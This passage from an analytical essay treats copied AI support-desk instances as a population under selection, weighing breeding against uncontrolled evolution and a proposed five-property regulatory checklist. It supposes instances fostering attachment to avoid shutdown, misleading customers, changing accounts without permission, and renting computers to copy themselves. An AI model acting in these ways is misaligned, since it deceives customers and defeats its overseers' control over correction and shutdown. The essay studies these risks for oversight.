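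Users can also select among instances. Suppose the company copies its 90 best instances ten times each and fills the remaining 100 places by keeping instances that customers have asked for again. One instance in ten has a habit of asking about customers' families, which doesn't affect its score. These instances should make up nine of the 90 winners and so 90 of the 900 copies. If they also make up half of the 100 that customers ask for, the share of instances with the habit rises from 10% to 14% in one round, even though the company only meant to accommodate customers who wanted a familiar helper.

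Hendrycks would probably say that instances that encourage emotional attachment are behaving selfishly, because attachment protects them from being switched off. Boudry thinks that such language explains little when people are doing the choosing. On that view, poodle genes don't manipulate anyone by making fluffy dogs, since people simply like fluffy dogs. Either description fits the rise from 10% to 14%, but the company's practical problem is that it hasn't decided whether it wants this trait.

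### Facts that would move a desk along the scale

Selection at a desk is close to ordinary breeding if a manager reads a sample of cases every Monday, compares customers' ratings with what happened, and picks the instances to copy. If software picks them by those ratings alone, people still set the criterion, but they know less about what they are breeding.

A process is not breeding just because a human wrote its rules. Ray wrote the rules that allotted processor time in Tierra, yet Tierra is a standard example of an ecosystem. The automated desk differs from Tierra because its score measures something other than success at spreading, and because the company can change the score if it dislikes the results. The second difference has no practical effect if nobody looks at the results.

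The desk would move further toward uncontrolled evolution if each instance had to pay for its computing time out of its earnings, and software copied it whenever it could afford a second place. The selection criterion would then be close to success at spreading. The markets that Pilgrim and colleagues built are an intermediate case. The researchers set the payment rules and controlled every replacement, but they never specified what a good agent was, and agents were selected through bankruptcy and profit. If instances could also rent computers and start their own copies, the company would lose control of reproduction, and evolution at the desk would be uncontrolled.

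The speed of copying also matters. The 1,000 rounds that take 19 years on a weekly schedule would take six weeks if software ranked the instances every hour, leaving people little time to notice a trend between rounds. A company also loses control of part of the selection when it depends on an instance too much to end it.

Some changes make selection less Darwinian without giving people more control. Boudry and Friederich observe that when innovations spread between lineages, lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens somewhat. Sharing notes across the desk has this effect, but a harmful note can still reach every instance.

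### Rana and Singh's five properties

Rana and Singh, in their July 2026 letter, support the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think that regulators can't use it without measurable thresholds. They propose checking an AI system for five properties. Applied to the support desk, the results are:

| Property | Support desk |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of instances | Partly: company software makes copies every week, but instances cannot |
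| Lasting inheritance of prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies | Yes: copies receive the whole folder |
| Variation through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, new tools or self-modification | Yes: instances rewrite their notes as they work |
| Selection through rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion | Yes: customers' marks decide which instances the company copies |
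| Access to browsers, shells, cloud services, robots or institutional workflows | Partly: instances can issue refunds and change accounts, but cannot rent computers |

The checklist correctly separates this desk from one with frozen weights and no notes, which would fail the second and third tests. It is less reliable for detecting when selection is absent. A chat product that keeps a private memory for each user and never copies memories between users would also show lasting memory, variation and pressure for engagement, even though no instance would leave more copies than any other.

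After each round, the company could plot the copies' scores against the scores of the instances they were copied from. In the worked example, the slope would be 0.56, the heritability of the score. A slope near zero would mean that the ranking mostly reflects luck, even on a desk that has all five properties. If the slope were steep, the company would know that selection is having an effect, but not which traits it is spreading.

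Rana and Singh would also make release decisions depend on several conditions. Agents must not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and they must run in isolated environments. Developers must be able to identify and revoke each variant, log risky actions independently, and run shutdown tests planned in advance. These conditions guard well against an ecosystem scenario developing, but much less well against mistakes in breeding, since a company could meet all of them while its instances got steadily better at misleading customers. Most are yes-or-no requirements, so a regulator can't use them to determine how much heritable change is too much.

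### What lineage records could reveal

The records that Rana and Singh propose would cover reward models and deployment settings as well as the material that instances inherit. This is useful because a change in how instances are scored can change their behaviour. If the company started lowering instances' scores for long answers in March and their advice got worse in April, it would want both facts in the same record.

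Ancestry records can also show how narrow a population has become. Pilgrim and colleagues traced their agents back to the 20 founders of each run. After 25 rounds of charging for tokens, an average of only 1.3 founders still had descendants, and in eight runs out of ten the whole population came from one founder. When agents were removed at random, the average was 6.7, although turnover was almost the same. Part of the difference must come from the rule that only the five most profitable agents could be parents, which would narrow the family tree even if profits were pure luck.

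The support desk has the same complication. After one round of copying, at most 100 of the original 1,000 instances have descendants. If scores depended only on luck, about 65 of those 100 would still have descendants after the second round. Only a number well below 65 would suggest that some lineages had an inherited advantage, and the company would still have to find out what that advantage was.

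Records would be most useful for tracing traits that nobody thought to measure. If a manager notices in June that instances are changing accounts without permission, the company can test saved folders from January to see whether the habit is new. It can then look for the instance in which the habit began and recall its descendants. It would need to act quickly, because a successful habit can spread to every instance on the desk within a few rounds.

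A family tree would miss habits that spread without any instance being copied, such as a shortcut that one instance adopts after reading another's case notes. To trace these, the company would also have to record which instances read which files. Saving every folder every week would produce 52,000 snapshots a year, which is affordable for text but could be expensive for full sets of weights. The folders would also contain customers' personal details, which the company might have to delete even if it needed them to trace a fault.
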